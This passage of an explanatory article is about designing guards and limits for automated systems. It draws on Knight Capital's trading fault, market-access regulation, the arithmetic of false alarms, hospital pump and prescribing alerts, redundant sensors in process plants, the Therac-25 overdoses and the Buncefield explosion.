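| Net position of the firm | $500 million | Never | $6.65 billion |

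The real pace was probably slower at first, because the fault later spread to more servers. At a tenth of the average pace, the guards in the first two rows would have triggered after 14 and 8 seconds, still early enough to prevent nearly all of the loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, even the loose limit of $500 million on the gross position would have kept the loss to about $35 million.

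The limit on the net position fails because shares held and shares sold short cancel out. With $3.5 billion held and $3.15 billion sold short, the net position was only $350 million, so the limit would have allowed every order.

These estimates also assume that the guard has current figures. If the guard's position reports had been five minutes late, Knight would have built up another $740 million in positions. A guard on positions should therefore count each order as it goes out. The SEC criticized Knight for position limits that left out orders still waiting to trade.

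Comparing the shares sent out with the shares ordered is the better guard here, because the customer's order sets the limit, as the purchase price does for a refund. The check has to count shares rather than orders, since a router may properly send many child orders for one parent. The $2 million limit on the 33 Account is harder to judge because Knight never enforced it, and staff would soon have raised it if ordinary business often took the account above that level.

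### What the rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system, including brokers that let customers trade through their connection. The main requirements took effect in July 2011. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order reaches the market:

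- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, added up for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- block orders that appear erroneous in price or size, either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

With limited exceptions, the broker itself must control these guards. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule requires both size limits and cumulative caps, but it lets the broker set the numbers.

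Knight had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that it complied with Rule 15c3-5. Its staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule, according to *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

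FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that some firms still have no reasonable limits and some have thresholds that do not fit their business. Others rely on several separate guards without adding up what one customer sends through different connections and exchanges. If each of five connections allows 100 orders a second, that customer can send 500 a second.

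European rules are more specific about speed. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the number of messages they send to exchanges. They must also disable the system automatically after a strategy has repeated a set number of times. A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), makes exchanges limit each member's orders per second. In its non-binding 2026 briefing, ESMA adds that firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops, a check that Knight lacked.

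None of these rules sets separate caps for AI. The market access rule applies to the broker whether a person or a program chose the trade. ESMA notes that the EU's trading rules do not specifically address AI, but it wants firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class trading as a high-risk use, as CMS, another law firm, notes in its summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

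The gap is wider for private investors. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trade shares (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026). The firm that passes those orders to an exchange must still apply the market access rule, but the rule's thresholds mainly protect brokers and the market, so an agent can lose its owner's savings in a hundred ordinary trades without breaching them. A month later two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended guardrails for these agents, such as funding limits and position limits.

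FINRA's guidance is also general. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's 2026 report suggests that AI agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Neither measure limits how much an agent may trade. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's next edition, published in December 2026, urges brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

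### When a burst is legitimate

Rate caps delay good actions as well as bad ones. If a product recall entitles 500 of the kettle shop's customers to refunds on the same day, the bucket of 10 refunds, refilled at 4 an hour, will spread the payments over five days. The shop can apologize for late refunds, but a delay can cost a trader a lot of money. The European cap on messages also counts cancellations, so a firm trying to withdraw its orders from a falling market could reach the cap when it most needs to send messages. A separate, larger bucket for cancellations would avoid most of this problem.

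Trading firms can usually set a rate cap above the level of a busy day and below that of a fault. ESMA expects firms to test that their systems can handle twice the highest trading volume of the past six months, so a cap below that level would block traffic they are supposed to be able to handle. Knight's fault went far above that level. Knight's router normally accounted for about 1% of US share trading, and if that was 60 million shares a day, the fault ran at more than fifty times the average rate. A cap at ten times the average would have allowed for a hectic opening and still caught the fault.

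Staff can also raise a cap for a known event, such as the recall. But they may forget to lower it again, as Citigroup did with its limit on price moves in 2020. FINRA recommends a set procedure for approving temporary increases and reversing them.

Comparing an agent's actions with the events that prompted them avoids this problem, because a rush of genuine orders raises both totals equally. But it works only where each action has a recorded cause, such as a customer's order or a returned item. When an agent decides for itself when to buy shares or send emails, there is no such record, so somebody has to choose a cap and accept some delays.

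## Setting the threshold: false alarms, missed faults and ignored warnings

Lowering a cap reduces missed faults but causes more false alarms. If the kettle shop holds refunds for review after the 50th in a day instead of the 100th, it catches smaller faults but also delays more good refunds on busy days. To reduce both errors, the check has to use better information, such as the purchase price.

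### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Faults are usually rare, and this makes false alarms a bigger problem than a guard's error rate suggests. Suppose a large retailer's agents take a million actions a year, of which ten are faulty. A guard catches 90% of the faults and wrongly stops only 0.1% of the good actions. In a year it produces

- 0.9 × 10 = 9 true alarms, and
- 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

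Fewer than 1% of the guard's alarms are true, even though it passes 99.9% of good actions. There are 100,000 good actions for every fault, so wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces 100 false alarms per fault.

In general, let q be the share of actions that are faulty, d the share of faulty actions that the guard stops, and f the share of good actions that it stops. The share of alarms that are true is then

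dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

Lowering f helps far more than raising d. Even if the guard caught all ten faults, 99% of its alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be true, the guard could wrongly stop only about nine good actions in a million, not counting any spurious trips from its own equipment.

If a clerk spends two minutes on each alarm, the year's alarms take 34 hours, or nearly four hours for each fault found. The retailer can spare that time. The harder problem is that the clerk will see about 110 good actions for every bad one, and may get into the habit of approving them all.

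### When a stop pays for itself

Whether a thousand false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that a particular action is faulty, H the harm that stopping it prevents if it is faulty, and C the cost of stopping it if it is good. On average, a stop prevents harm of pH and costs (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)H gives the usual form of the rule:

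p / (1 − p) > C / H

The left side is the odds that the action is faulty. Suppose a wrong stop costs the retailer $5 in staff time and goodwill, and a faulty action loses $4,000. C/H is then 1/800, so the retailer should stop any action with more than about a 0.12% chance of being faulty. The alarms in the example have odds of 9 to 1,000, about seven times that threshold. Although 99% of these alarms are false, they prevent $36,000 of losses at a cost of $5,000. If each fault lost only a $40 kettle, the same guard would prevent $360 of losses and still cost $5,000.

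By these totals, a guard can do more good than harm even when its threshold is badly placed. The actions far above the limit may be mostly faults while those just above it are nearly all good, in which case a higher limit would be better. The best threshold is the size at which the odds of a fault equal C/H. Few firms can calculate this point because they don't know how many faults they have missed, but even rough figures for C and H are enough to tell whether a limit should be tight or loose.

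A soft limit prevents harm only when somebody acts on the warning, so H must be multiplied by the share of true warnings that people act on. If the retailer's clerk acted on 7% of the true warnings, the guard would prevent about $2,500 of losses, which might not cover the cost of the clerk's time. False alarms have a direct cost, and they can also reduce the losses prevented by making people less likely to act on true warnings.

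### Wide limits and heavy tails

An absurdity bound avoids most of this arithmetic because good actions almost never reach it. How far out the bound must be depends on how quickly actions become rarer as they get larger.

Take two companies whose ordinary payments look much alike. In both, half of all payments are below about $150 and one in a hundred is above $1,000. At the first company, the share of payments above x dollars is

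10^(−x/500)

This is a thin tail, in which every additional $500 makes payments ten times rarer. At the second company, the share above x dollars, for any x over 100, is

(100/x)²

This is a heavy tail, because x has to more than triple for payments to become ten times rarer, however large x already is. The table shows how many false alarms each company can expect per million good payments.

| Limit | False alarms, thin tail | False alarms, heavy tail |
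|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $2,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| $3,000 | 1 | 1,111 |
| $5,000 | 0.0001 | 400 |
| $10,000 | Practically none | 100 |
| $100,000 | Practically none | 1 |

The first company can set a limit of $3,000 and expect one false alarm in a million payments. This limit catches any error that multiplies a typical $150 payment by more than 20. The second company needs a limit of $100,000 to have equally few false alarms, and that limit catches only errors that multiply a typical payment by about 700 or more. Two extra zeros would turn a $150 payment into $15,000, which is over the first company's limit but well under the second's.

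Payments, network traffic and price moves usually have heavy tails, so a large value is only weak evidence of a fault. For these quantities, a limit wide enough to allow legitimate actions lets most errors through, though it still stops extreme ones such as an $81 trillion credit.

Checking a different quantity can avoid the heavy tail. The second company's payments run from $100 to more than $100,000, but if each one settles an invoice, the ratio of payment to invoice should always be close to 1. A limit of 1.1 on that ratio would catch a doubled payment of any size. For payments without an invoice, the company has to accept either more false alarms or more missed faults.

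### Fixed limits and limits learned from history

A fixed limit also goes out of date. If the kettle shop grows to 90 refunds a day, a limit of 100 that once left plenty of room will stop good refunds every week. An adaptive limit avoids this by recalculating the threshold from recent data. The shop might hold refunds for review once the day's count exceeds 1.5 times the average of the previous seven days. With 30 refunds a day, the limit starts at 45, and it rises as the shop grows.

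An adaptive limit can adjust to the fault it is meant to catch, like a drift detector that keeps recalculating its expected value. Suppose the agent's bad refunds build up slowly, so that its total number of refunds per day grows by 10% each day. Each day's count is then about 1.44 times the average of the week before, which is just under the limit, so the guard never triggers. After 30 days the agent makes about 520 refunds a day.

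A sudden fault can also raise the limit. If the agent makes 500 refunds in one day before somebody stops it, the seven-day average jumps to 97 and the limit to about 146. For the next week, the agent could make more than four times the normal number of refunds without an alarm. Using the median, the middle value of the seven days, would keep the limit at 45, because one extreme day hardly moves it. The shop could also leave out days when staff found a fault, but neither method stops the slow drift.

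A fixed limit above the adaptive one does catch the growing fault. With a fixed limit of 100 refunds a day, the shop would catch it on the 13th day, after about 350 bad refunds. This is late, but the loss of around $14,000 is much smaller than it would be without the limit. Someone still has to review the fixed limit from time to time, and should raise it only after checking that the growth in refunds is genuine.

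The same problem affects guards that learn from people's decisions. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes how Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the number of drug warnings that doctors see. They trained a program on warnings that doctors had overridden, and it predicted overrides with 91–96% accuracy, so a hospital could hide the warnings that doctors were likely to override anyway. But where doctors override 93% of warnings, a program that always predicted an override would be 93% accurate. Predicting what doctors will do also doesn't show whether they are right, so the program may hide warnings that they wrongly ignore.

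### Dose limits in infusion pumps

Hospitals have the best measurements of how people respond to warnings, because infusion pumps and prescribing programs record each warning and what the user did next. A "smart" pump compares the programmed dose or rate with the limits the hospital has set for that drug in the pump's drug library.

Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who all work for the infusion pump maker Baxter, analyzed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020 (*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, 2026). For each of three kinds of alert, the table gives the average rate across institutions and the total number of infusions that staff reprogrammed or stopped after the alert.

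| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden | Alerts counted as "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None (no override possible) | 289,650 |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

The third kind is a slew limit that only warns. It produced the most alerts and the highest override rate, probably because nurses often change a rate on purpose as a patient's condition changes. Nurses override most of their soft warnings, and the Citigroup trader likewise overrode the soft ones among his 711 warnings.

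Hard limits account for 68% of the good catches, but this figure is weak evidence of how much harm they prevent. A nurse cannot continue past a hard limit, so Souza and colleagues count every hard alert as a good catch, whether or not the dose was wrong. They also had no patient information, so they could not tell how many of the original doses would have caused injury.

Other pump studies have the same problem. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 systematic review, cites a study in which pumps "averted" 36,942 departures from the set limits in 124,229 infusions. Even if all of these were real errors, most might have been harmless. *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, describes a study in which observers watched nurses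 use smart pumps and found at least one error in 60% of infusions, but harm was rare.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years in newborn intensive care at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, and checked whether some of the alarms were right. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, about one in 2,300 starts, with programmed doses as high as 29 times the maximum. The researchers reviewed 20 of the blocked attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have raised the rate on purpose to fill the tubing faster, because filling it can take an hour at the normal rate.

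The soft maximum triggered 10,168 warnings, and nurses overrode 79% of them. Many of the doses were only 20–50% above the soft limit. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts, including 415 for one painkiller. A limit that doesn't fit a patient repeats the same warning at every adjustment, so the total number of warnings can overstate how many separate decisions the nurses questioned.

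The hard limits in the Baxter data triggered about once in 46 infusions, or 50 times as often as the hard maximum in Cincinnati. The two figures cover different drugs and settings, and Baxter's includes hard limits other than maximums. Still, one in 46 is a high rate for limits that block only absurd values. Either staff often enter extreme values, or many of these limits are close to doses that patients need. Staff can also bypass even hard limits by running an infusion in a basic mode without the drug library. They used this mode for 4% of infusions in the Baxter data and 13% in Cincinnati.

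### The errors that dose limits miss

Helsinki University Hospital used deliberate errors to test the dose limits in its newborn unit before switching them on. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022, *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*) set each limit 10% above the highest usual dose and programmed the pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms. All 32 tenfold errors triggered a warning, but only 38 of the 64 twofold and fivefold errors did.

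The results for the painkiller fentanyl show why. The usual dose ranged from 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram an hour, and the limit was 2.2. If a baby needs 0.5 and a nurse doubles the dose by mistake, the pump delivers 1, which is a normal dose for another baby. The limit has to allow for the baby who needs the most, so it gives little protection to the one who needs the least. When the researchers entered one drug's rate for another, the limits caught only 24 of 98 errors.

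None of the usual doses triggered a warning, which was certain in advance because every limit was above them. The researchers left the highest doses of two heart drugs out of the test, although doctors sometimes use them. They made all the limits soft because a baby in intensive care may need more than the usual maximum.

Many injuries have causes other than the dose a nurse enters. Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2008), in *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, reviewed the records of 4,604 adults in intensive care at two hospitals, before and after the hospitals introduced smart pumps. They found 100 preventable injuries from intravenous drugs. Only four, two before the change and two after, involved errors that the pumps' checks were designed to catch. Overdoses played a part in 29 of the 100, but more often staff had failed to monitor the patient or to act when a problem appeared.

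Husch and colleagues made a similar estimate at another hospital. They surveyed infusions on ordinary pumps, found 37 wrong infusion rates and 14 wrong drugs, and estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors (figures from *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*). Hospitals have improved their drug libraries since these studies, but a better dose limit cannot catch a normal dose of the wrong drug or ensure that somebody checks on the patient an hour later.

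### Prescribing alerts and alert fatigue

Prescribing software checks orders earlier, when a doctor enters them, and can warn about a high dose, an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarizes the research from 2015 to early 2023. One of the reviews it covers, by Poly and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the type of alert. In another, by Carli and colleagues, between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant.

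With ranges this wide, an override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are ignoring good advice or rejecting bad advice. Researchers reviewed overrides in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017 and judged about four in five appropriate, according to a summary by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals. The inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as the others to be associated with actual or potential injuries from drugs. These figures imply that about 60% of the actual or potential injuries were associated with the fifth of overrides that were inappropriate.

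Injuries may still be few even when clinicians override many alerts. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes an earlier study that drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven drug injuries in their sample.

The usual explanation for bad overrides is alert fatigue, in which frequent irrelevant warnings lead people to dismiss important ones too. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alarms can create. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have seldom measured alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert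 fatigue in measurable terms and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

A high override rate may have nothing to do with fatigue. If most warnings are irrelevant, a doctor would override most of them even on the first day. Ray and colleagues therefore propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier level. The Cincinnati pump data come close to this, with the override rate rising from 71% in 2014 to 76% in 2016. But the study doesn't show whether the additional overrides were inappropriate, so the rise is weak evidence of fatigue.

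Removing bad warnings helps a hospital in either case, but removing warnings at random would help only if fatigue is the cause. The agency's review includes two studies in which hospitals removed or modified inappropriate allergy warnings for penicillin-like antibiotics. Prescribing became safer, and severe allergic reactions did not increase.

### Do the warnings prevent harm?

Alerts change what doctors prescribe. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found that prescribing improved in 58. Dose-range checks, the closest equivalent to a size limit, could be judged separately in seven of the studies, and six of those found an improvement.

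The more rigorous studies were less favorable. Eight of the 13 randomized trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which compared the periods before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Only 11 of the 69 studies reported what happened to patients, and seven of these found a benefit. The agency's review similarly rates the evidence that alerts reduce medication errors as moderate and the evidence that they reduce injuries as low.

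A warning can be useful even if people usually override it. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes a study by Chertow and colleagues in which prescribing software suggested doses for patients with weak kidneys. Only 15% of the 97,151 alerts led to a change, but 67% of prescriptions had an appropriate dose with the software, compared with 54% without it.

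Direct comparisons of soft and hard limits are rare. The agency's review describes two randomized trials of alerts against prescribing certain drugs together with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Soft alerts had no clear effect, while an alert that was almost a hard stop greatly reduced these prescriptions. The second trial also showed that a hard stop can have drawbacks.

### A stop that worked too well

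Brian Strom and colleagues ran the trial at two hospitals in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. Taking warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, their ethics board at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so obviously better that it would be unethical to withhold it from some patients.

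The researchers randomly divided almost 2,000 clinicians into two groups. In one, a near-hard stop in the software blocked an order for the second drug unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The other group used the hospitals' existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the alerts in the first group and 14% in the second.

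The ethics board ended the trial after six months. Four patients in the near-hard stop group had gone without a drug they needed, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four was harmed.

The near-hard stop triggered 194 times, and clinicians dropped 111 of those orders. If they had responded as they did under the existing system, they would have dropped about 26, so the stop prevented roughly 85 additional orders but caused four delays. By the cost rule, it did more good than harm unless the average delay was more than 21 times as harmful as the average prevented order. The trial didn't measure either harm, and some of the 85 patients may have needed both drugs. The board's decision is therefore hard to criticize, but the trial is weak evidence that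 the stop was bad for patients overall.

### A few hard limits or many warnings

Unlike warnings, wide, hard limits seldom interrupt good actions, and users can't override them. In Cincinnati, the hard maximum rarely triggered, and three-quarters of the stops that the researchers reviewed were real discrepancies. The soft maximum had a much worse record, with nurses changing or cancelling only 21% of the infusions that triggered it.

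However, wide limits miss most errors. They let through the doubled dose of fentanyl, and the pumps' checks matched only four of the 100 injuries in intensive care. Hard limits are therefore not enough on their own, but they are still worth having because they catch some of the most dangerous errors, and a limit that hardly ever triggers adds almost no burden.

A system with many graded warnings can catch errors that fall below the hard limit. The soft maximum in Cincinnati led nurses to reprogram or cancel 2,093 infusions, 13 times the number that the hard maximum blocked. Each warning takes a nurse only a few seconds, and a patient who needs a high dose can still receive it.

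But those seconds add up, and warnings are useful only if somebody competent reads them. Souza and colleagues recorded 3.8 million alerts that staff could override, and staff changed the infusion after fewer than 4% of them. A company checking a million agent actions would also need people to read its warnings, but it could enforce hard limits on any number of actions without needing anyone to read a warning.

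With better information, a system can also give fewer warnings without missing more errors. In a study by Shah and colleagues, described in the agency's review, two commercial programs checked the same patients' prescriptions. The program that used more of each patient's record gave 93% fewer alerts and still caught more real problems. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* describes another system that gave alerts for only 0.4% of drug orders, and 85% of those alerts were clinically valid. However, 60% of the alerts came after the patient had received the drug, because the patient's condition had changed.

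Hard limits and warnings work best together when the designer uses them for different actions. A hard limit should sit at a level that legitimate actions almost never reach, with a quick way to contact someone who can lift it. Below that level, a warning is worth keeping only if it improves enough decisions to justify the interruptions. CRICO's summary recommends suppressing alerts that clinicians rightly override, which is sensible as long as someone has checked that the overrides were right.

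After the trial, the Philadelphia hospitals kept having a pharmacist call whenever a clinician ordered both drugs. These calls had changed far fewer orders than the near-hard stop, but some of the unchanged orders were correct. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and some of them, such as certain patients with HIV, needed the combination.

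## Industrial interlocks and the independence of the guard

A hard limit that almost never triggers can be broken for months before anyone notices. Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their engineers can estimate how likely a guard is to fail when the plant needs it. The reliability of that estimate depends mostly on whether the guard and the system it guards can fail together.

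### Sensor, logic and valve

When a storage tank fills with petrol from a pipeline, an ordinary control system measures the level and adjusts a control valve. If that valve sticks open, the tank overflows. Lundteigen and Rausand use a tank like this in their reliability lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, to introduce the safety instrumented system, the standard automatic guard in process plants. Its sensor measures the level, its logic solver (a dedicated computer or a set of relays) compares the reading with the trip point, and its final element, here a shutdown valve, cuts off the flow.

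None of these parts belongs to the control system. The tank therefore has two level sensors, two logic units and two valves, and the safety system closes its own valve whatever the control system is doing. The tank is in its safe state when that valve is closed and the level is steady. The trip also has to finish before the tank overflows. If petrol would spill ten minutes after the level passes the trip point, a valve that takes twelve minutes to close will not prevent the spill.

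The trip works only if all three parts work, so its probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. If the valve jams one time in a hundred, the trip fails at least that often, however good the sensor is.

### How reliable the guard has to be

Engineers call an occasion when the guard should act a "demand". They rate a safety system by its probability of failure on demand, which the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 divide into bands called safety integrity levels. Level 1 runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Each higher level is ten times stricter, and level 4 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

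To find out which level a tank needs, a company can use layers of protection analysis. It starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose the control valve sticks open once in ten years, the operator misses one high-level alarm in ten, and the safety system fails on one demand in a hundred. The tank then overflows

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year,

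or once in 10,000 years. If the company will accept only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs a safety system that is ten times better, or another layer.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the original fault is a stuck level gauge and the alarm uses the same gauge, the alarm will stay silent. The operator then gets no warning, and the tank overflows ten times as often as the calculation predicts. Companies do make mistakes of this kind. After an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, British fuel sites had to complete such assessments by June 2007. UKOPA (2008), an association of pipeline operators, reports that regulators found fundamental errors in a sample of them. Reviewers of fuel-storage studies also found that companies dealt inconsistently with links between the original fault and the layers meant to contain it.

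### One, two or three sensors

The failures that matter most are hidden ones, where a sensor can no longer trip but shows no outward sign of the fault. Let λ be the number of hidden failures per sensor per year and T the time between tests in years. The formulas below are approximations for small λT. They assume that every test finds every hidden failure and that staff then repair it.

A hidden failure occurs on average halfway between two tests, so a single sensor is out of order for a share of the time equal to

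λT/2

With λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, this is 0.01, so the sensor fails on one demand in a hundred.

With two sensors, either of which can trip the valve, protection is lost only when both have failed. At time t after a test, the probability of this is about (λt)², and its average over the whole interval is

(λT)²/3

This comes to 0.00013, or one demand in 7,500. Engineers call the arrangement one-out-of-two voting.

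In two-out-of-three voting, the valve closes when at least two of three sensors report a high level. Any two failures disable it, and three sensors make three possible pairs, so the probability is three times as large:

(λT)²

This is 0.0004, or one demand in 2,500. On these figures, a second sensor makes the measurement 75 times more reliable. The calculation is valid only if the sensors fail independently.

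### When the copies fail together

Sensors of the same make, on the same tank, in the care of the same technician, can fail for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The usual model assigns a share β of the hidden failures to causes that disable all the sensors at once, and adds

βλT/2

to the probability of failure on demand. With β at 5%, the extra term is 0.0005. For one-out-of-two voting, the remaining 95% of failures contribute only 0.00012, so the total is 0.00062 and four-fifths of it comes from common causes. For two-out-of-three voting the total is 0.00086, with 58% from common causes.

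The extra term is β times the failure probability of a single sensor, as given in KIVI's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025), slides from the Dutch engineers' association. Identical copies therefore cannot make the failure probability more than 1/β times lower than a single sensor's, and 1/β is 20 in this example. If any of three sensors could trip the valve, the total would fall from 0.00062 to 0.00050, and adding a hundred more would not lower it further. When sensors are more reliable, shared causes account for a larger share of the failure probability. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a two-out-of-three system with more reliable sensors and a β of 10%, that share is about 87%.

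Analysts estimate β for a new installation rather than measuring it directly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plants, describes a method in which analysts grade the design from A to E in eight categories, add up the points for those grades and divide by 51,000. A design with the worst grade in every category gets a β of 0.3, and one with the best grade in every category gets 0.001. β affects the result more than any other number, and the analysts' judgement can change it by a factor of up to 300.

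### Spurious trips

Sensors can also fail in the other direction, by reporting a high level in a half-empty tank. If either of two sensors can close the valve, either can also close it by mistake, so the second sensor doubles the rate of spurious trips. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives approximate formulas for the rate in each arrangement. The table applies them to sensors that each fail this way once in ten years, take a day to repair and share 5% of their failures.

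| Sensors that must agree | Failure on demand, if independent | Failure on demand, with 5% common cause | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.01 | 0.01 | One in 10 years |
| One of two | 0.00013 | 0.00062 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.02 | One in about 200 years |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.00086 | One in about 190 years |

Two-out-of-three voting prevents most spurious trips but gives slightly less protection and requires a third sensor. But voting doesn't help when all the sensors respond to the same misleading event. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a fire detector that reacts to reflected sunlight. Three detectors facing the same reflection would all signal a fire, and the system would trip.

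A spurious trip loses production and stresses the equipment. It can also be dangerous, because restarting a plant has its own risks, and an airbag that inflates by mistake at full speed may cause a crash. Whether a second sensor is worth the extra trips depends on how much worse an accident is than a trip. If the tank has one demand in ten years, going from one sensor to one-out-of-two voting prevents about 0.00094 accidents a year and adds 0.1 spurious trips, so it is worthwhile only if an accident is more than about 107 times as bad as a trip. A petrol overflow may well be that bad. One sensor could be the better choice for a plant where a stop ruins an expensive batch and the accident is a small spill.

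Ye adds that operators who lose trust in a guard may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function.

### The same error in two radiation machines

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with X-rays or electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

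The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It assigned the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion without giving a reason.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, around a hundred times as much, in less than a second. He died five months later. A second patient in Tyler died in the same way that spring.

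A check for absurdly high values of the measured dose would not have caught this error, because the overdose saturated the chambers that measured the beam and made them read low. The console showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", but too late, and it let the operator continue. The operator, used to a machine that often stopped for no serious reason, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

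The Therac-20 contained the same software error. The University of Chicago used one for teaching, and its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students started to practise on it. After the deaths in Tyler, a physicist at the university traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and nobody had been hurt.

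This comparison is unusually good evidence for an independent guard, because the machines had the same software error but different hardware protection. It covers only one error and one type of beam fault, so it doesn't establish how many other accidents the old interlocks would have prevented. The Therac-25 also had other errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, changed it, and told users that its analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. Four more overdoses followed, the last caused by a software error unrelated to the one in Tyler.

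The US Food and Drug Administration then insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable, which put the right equipment in the beam's path. AECL also added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too strong. The circuit's designers did not need to predict the next software error, and according to Leveson and Turner, it protected patients against a wide range of hardware and software faults.

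### Buncefield

Therac-25 had no independent guard against some of its most dangerous faults. The Buncefield depot's independent guard used a separate sensor but still failed.

*Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, acting as the Competent Authority, describes how Tank 912 began to fill with petrol from a pipeline on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. The control room's three high-level alarms all used that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch above them should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it did not work either. The tank overflowed at 05:37. By the time the vapor exploded, just after six, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people and burned more than 20 tanks, but killed nobody.

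The switch had a lever that let technicians test it. The switch worked when the lever was horizontal, and a padlock was supposed to hold it there. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch, apparently thought the padlock was there to deter tampering and left it off. The lever could therefore stay down after a test or fall by itself, which disabled the switch.

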